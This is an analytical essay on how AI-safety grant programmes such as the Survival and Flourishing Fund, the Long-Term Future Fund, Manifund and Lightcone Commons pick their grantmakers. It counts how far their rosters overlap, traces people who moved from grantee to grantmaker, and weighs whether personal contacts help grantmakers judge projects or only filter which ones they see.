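Anonymity could also explain part of the difference. A well-known blogger is used to public attention and has less reason than a government adviser to keep a role with Tallinn's fund private. In 2024, six of the 12 recommenders were unnamed, so anywhere from three to nine of the 12 could have been writers or organisers.

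The table also gives every place equal weight, although some places control far more money than others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33m in its 2025 round, while the Long-Term Future Fund has granted just under $35m since it began, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. So one of the three anonymous recommenders in 2025 may well have directed more money than several of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers combined.

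### How many people serve in more than one scheme

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also names 18 of its roughly 40 Speculators. They are not in the occupation table because the fund gives neither their jobs nor the dates it invited them, but they can be included in a count of overlap. With them, the rosters contain 55 people.

Eight of the 55 people have had roles at more than one of the four organisations, and one of them, Habryka, has had roles at three. Adam Gleave, Hubinger and Larsen served at both the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund, and Parikh served at both the Long-Term Future Fund and Lightcone Commons. Zvi Mowshowitz, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky have roles with both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons.

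It is hard to tell whether eight is a lot without a comparison. Suppose every organisation had picked its people at random from one pool of 100 qualified candidates. Manifund has 19 people on these rosters and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has 24, so on average they would share 19 × 24 ÷ 100, or about 4.6 people. The table gives the same comparison for every pair.

| Pair of organisations | People in common | Expected from a pool of 100 |
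|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund | 3 | 2.5 |
| Long-Term Future Fund and Survival and Flourishing Fund | 1 | 3.1 |
| Long-Term Future Fund and Lightcone Commons | 2 | 1.0 |
| Manifund and Survival and Flourishing Fund | 0 | 4.6 |
| Manifund and Lightcone Commons | 0 | 1.5 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons | 4 | 1.9 |

The groups overlap unevenly. Half of Lightcone's evaluators also have a role with Tallinn's fund, while Manifund and Tallinn's fund have nobody in common. If Manifund and Tallinn's fund had both drawn at random from the same hypothetical pool of 100 people, the chance of no overlap would be about 0.3%. Including other known Manifund regrantors, such as Ethan Perez and Leopold Aschenbrenner, doesn't produce a match either.

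These rosters look more like two overlapping groups, linked by Habryka and Parikh, than one small group rotating through every scheme. Manifund's rules probably explain some of the separation, because it prefers people without easy access to other grant money, and Speculators have that access. Some of the 22 or so anonymous Speculators could also be Manifund regrantors.

There is more overlap within Tallinn's fund. It has named 12 people who served as recommenders in 2024 or 2025, and six of them are also named Speculators: Gyevnár, Mowshowitz, Soares, Solaiman, Turan and Nell Watson. At most 21 people served as recommenders in those two years, so at least 29% were also Speculators at some point. All of them could have been, because many Speculators are anonymous.

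The people who bring applications into a round are often the people who judge them. Recommenders' own estimates don't count towards the value of their earlier grants, but a panel could still value a colleague's finds more generously than a stranger's. Six or more colleagues hold both roles, so there are many opportunities for this to happen.

The organisations are linked through money too. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, $522,000 for Longview Philanthropy and $90,000 for Manifund, together about 6% of the round. The Long-Term Future Fund applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1m to $1.5m in 2021. A researcher rejected by one of these organisations can still apply to the others, but their budgets are not fully independent.

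### Four people who moved between schemes

Habryka joined the Long-Term Future Fund's committee in 2018 and was still on it when the fund closed. He was a recommender for Tallinn in 2021. He and Andrew Critch designed the Speculators' programme, and both have budgets in it. Manifund put him on its 2026 wish list. If he accepts, he will have had a role at all four organisations in the count. Lightcone Infrastructure, which he runs, receives grants from Tallinn's fund, including $420,000 from Speculators before the 2024 round ended. The fund does not say which Speculators approved that money.

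Gleave had a less usual start, making several grants in 2017 as part of a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one of them, drawn at random, decides where it goes. He was a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund from 2020 to 2022, according to Manifund, while working on a doctorate at Berkeley. He then ran the research group FAR AI and took a Manifund budget. Tallinn's recommenders put $919,000 towards FAR AI in 2025, so Gleave has experience of both making and receiving grants.

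Hubinger was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute when he became a guest manager in 2021. That spring the fund gave Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year of independent AI safety research. Hubinger had been mentoring Shimi for about an hour a week, so he took no part in the vote or the final discussion. Gleave, who wrote up the grant, counted the mentoring in its favour because independent researchers often struggle without supervision.

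At Manifund, that kind of relationship was a reason for Hubinger to make a grant himself, as with Timaeus. In 2025 Manifund wrote that a grant from Hubinger to the MATS training programme was less exciting than grants to his own MATS mentees, who had less money and visibility.

Aschenbrenner helped choose regrantors as a member of the FTX Future Fund's team, then worked at OpenAI. By early 2025 he was a Manifund regrantor, and Manifund's website was quoting his praise for the research group Epoch AI. *The AI investing boom gets its posterboy* (Garfinkle, 2025) reported that the hedge fund he founded had more than $1.5bn under management by October 2025. Manifund's 2026 list describes him as an investor. Manifund admits that inviting investors is a little confusing, since they may not need its money to make grants, but thinks the skills are similar.

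None of these four seems to have got a second role by answering an advert. Each had already made grants or hired grantmakers, and it is sensible for the next funder to value that experience. The first appointment therefore matters a great deal, because it gives a person a record.

### From grantee to grantmaker

At least four of Manifund's first ten regrantors in 2025 had received grants from the field's funders or worked on projects that did. Manifund pointed to three: Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, Epoch AI co-founder Tamay Besiroglu, and Lisa Thiergart, who had been at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

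The fourth is Joel Becker, whom Manifund recruited through its open call in 2023. Two years earlier, the Long-Term Future Fund had given him $42,000 for research on forecasting and pandemics during his economics doctorate. Gleave and Hubinger were on the fund's committee at the time, and both became Manifund regrantors in the same year as Becker. This earlier connection makes him a weaker example of who can be found through open applications.

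In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave David Krueger's lab at Cambridge $200,000 for doctoral students and computing. It expected to recover up to $120,000 from any later grant by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because it thought Tallinn's advisers would want to support Krueger too. By about 2024 Lauro Langosco, a member of the lab, was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, and by February 2025 Krueger was a Speculator.

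Funders have good reasons to recruit former grantees. The funder has seen their work, probably over several years, and the grantees know from experience how a late payment or a vague rejection affects a small project. They also tend to supervise or hire the kind of people who will need grants next.

But an earlier funder has already approved of anyone who enters this way. If that funder undervalued some kind of research, the people who do it are less likely to have the grants, organisation and reputation that get them invited to choose the next grantees. This neglect can then last for years without anyone intending it.

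Manifund has since more or less formalised the path from grantee to regrantor. Its 2026 wish list has a group for founders and successful grantees, which includes four people who received early funding from Manifund's regrantors, among them the heads of Timaeus and Eleos AI. Manifund thinks successful founders recognise other good founders and know many promising people. It doesn't compare former grantees' choices with those of other regrantors.

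### Whether contacts are a skill or a filter

Defenders of these rosters can argue that the field is small and that knowing it well is part of the job. This argument has considerable merit, especially for the early years. Gleave wrote in 2021 that only one university lab in the world had a critical mass of people working on technical AI safety, and he was a student there. The conflict policy EA Funds used at about that time covers the case where the only evaluator who understands a research area shares a house with the applicant. The fund might still make the grant, after careful discussion and perhaps outside advice, because it preferred a conflicted evaluation to a much worse one or none.

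Personal contact also provides information about candidates. Hubinger knew how Shimi worked because they spoke every week. The EA Funds work tests also suggest this, since closer contacts scored better than distant ones, though nobody tested complete strangers.

The opposing view is that a funder who recruits through contacts gets people who know the same projects and share the same blind spots. Mowshowitz made this complaint about Tallinn's panel in 2021. Gleave himself described a version of this problem when he explained the grant to Krueger's lab. He noted that effective altruism had influenced a large share of the people in AI safety, and called this a failure to reach the much larger pool of AI researchers outside the movement. He hoped that university labs would recruit some of them.

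*Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* shows, in a small example, how asking contacts for ideas can lead back to people they have already funded. A Manifund regrantor found that the people they asked weren't in the habit of looking for new opportunities. One suggested Greg Sadler, whom that person had already funded. The regrantor thought a better way of asking might have helped.

Shared contacts matter more in some kinds of scheme than in others. Suppose there are 1,000 promising projects and each of ten grantmakers knows 100 of them. If their contacts overlap only by chance, the ten together know about 650 projects. If they all know the same 80 and each knows another 20 that nobody else does, they know only 280.

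This is a serious loss for regrantors, since the main reason to have them is to find projects that others miss, but it is less clear that it is one for a committee. In the first version, only one or two members on average know each project the group knows, so the committee would have few opinions to compare. In the second, all ten members have an opinion on the 80 shared projects. A fund that receives plenty of open applications may prefer the second version, because it needs its members to judge projects more than to find them.

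The roster counts can't settle the disagreement, because both views predict that funders will keep choosing people they know. But they are evidence against the simplest version of each view. If qualified people were so scarce that every funder had to use the same ones, or if one clique controlled all the appointments, Manifund and Tallinn's fund should share at least a few names.

The field's growth provides a slightly better test. If schemes reused people because candidates were scarce, new schemes should need to do so less as the field grows. Yet five of Lightcone's eight evaluators in 2026 had already served at another organisation in the count, although the field had many more researchers and funders than in 2021. This is some evidence against scarcity as the explanation. But a new platform that asks donors to trust its evaluators has a strong reason to start with people who have a record,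 so its later rounds will be more informative.

People's occupations and employers are also weak evidence of their opinions. At least five of the 55 people work or have worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but they may still disagree about grants. Ten people from ten employers may all have learned what good research looks like from the same few mentors. To find out whether outsiders would choose better grants, a funder would have to give some of them money to grant and track the results.

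### Schemes that looked for outsiders

Some schemes have tried to use rules to widen the range of people they choose. The FTX Future Fund promised to avoid a "who's who", but the list of people it chose is secret, so a comparison is possible only for Manifund and Tallinn's fund.

The recommenders on Tallinn's Fairness Track differ most clearly from the others. In 2025 all three were named: Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár, both at Carnegie Mellon, and Solaiman at Hugging Face. None of them appears at the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund or Lightcone Commons. On the Main Track, two of the four named recommenders ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the Fairness Track's first year, most of its money went to groups that no other track supported. The rule seems to have brought in people with different contacts, though two of the three share a network through their university.

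Outsiders also tend to become insiders quickly. Gyevnár and Solaiman had both been named Speculators by February 2025, which gives them more influence and probably helps explain why the Speculators stopped overlooking the Fairness Track's favourites.

The Freedom Track looks less unusual. Its named members in both years were Watson and Mowshowitz, and Mowshowitz is among the best-connected people in the count. A track can reserve places for a set of concerns without recruiting anyone new, and people who are sceptical of effective altruism can still be insiders.

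Manifund's coverage criterion had mixed results. Nine of its first ten regrantors in 2025 each listed a different employer, and the tenth, Richard Ngo, was independent. But six of the ten were at research groups, compared with three of the ten people identified from 2023. Manifund had narrowed the programme to AI safety by 2025, and the criterion was about places, subjects and rival companies more than occupations. Manifund has made little progress even on covering rival companies. Six of the 34 people on the 2026 wish list, including Becker, work at Anthropic, and Manifund lists none as working at OpenAI.

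An open advert can also reach outsiders, and EA Funds used one to hire its two full-time leaders in 2026. Loïc Watine had last worked at Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation on global poverty, and Lowe Lundin had once worked on AI in venture capital and finance. Neither appears on any other roster here, and nobody in the count has a career much like Watine's. Lundin was closer to the field than his early career suggests, though. He co-founded Impact Academy, which Tallinn's recommenders supported with $72,000 in 2024.
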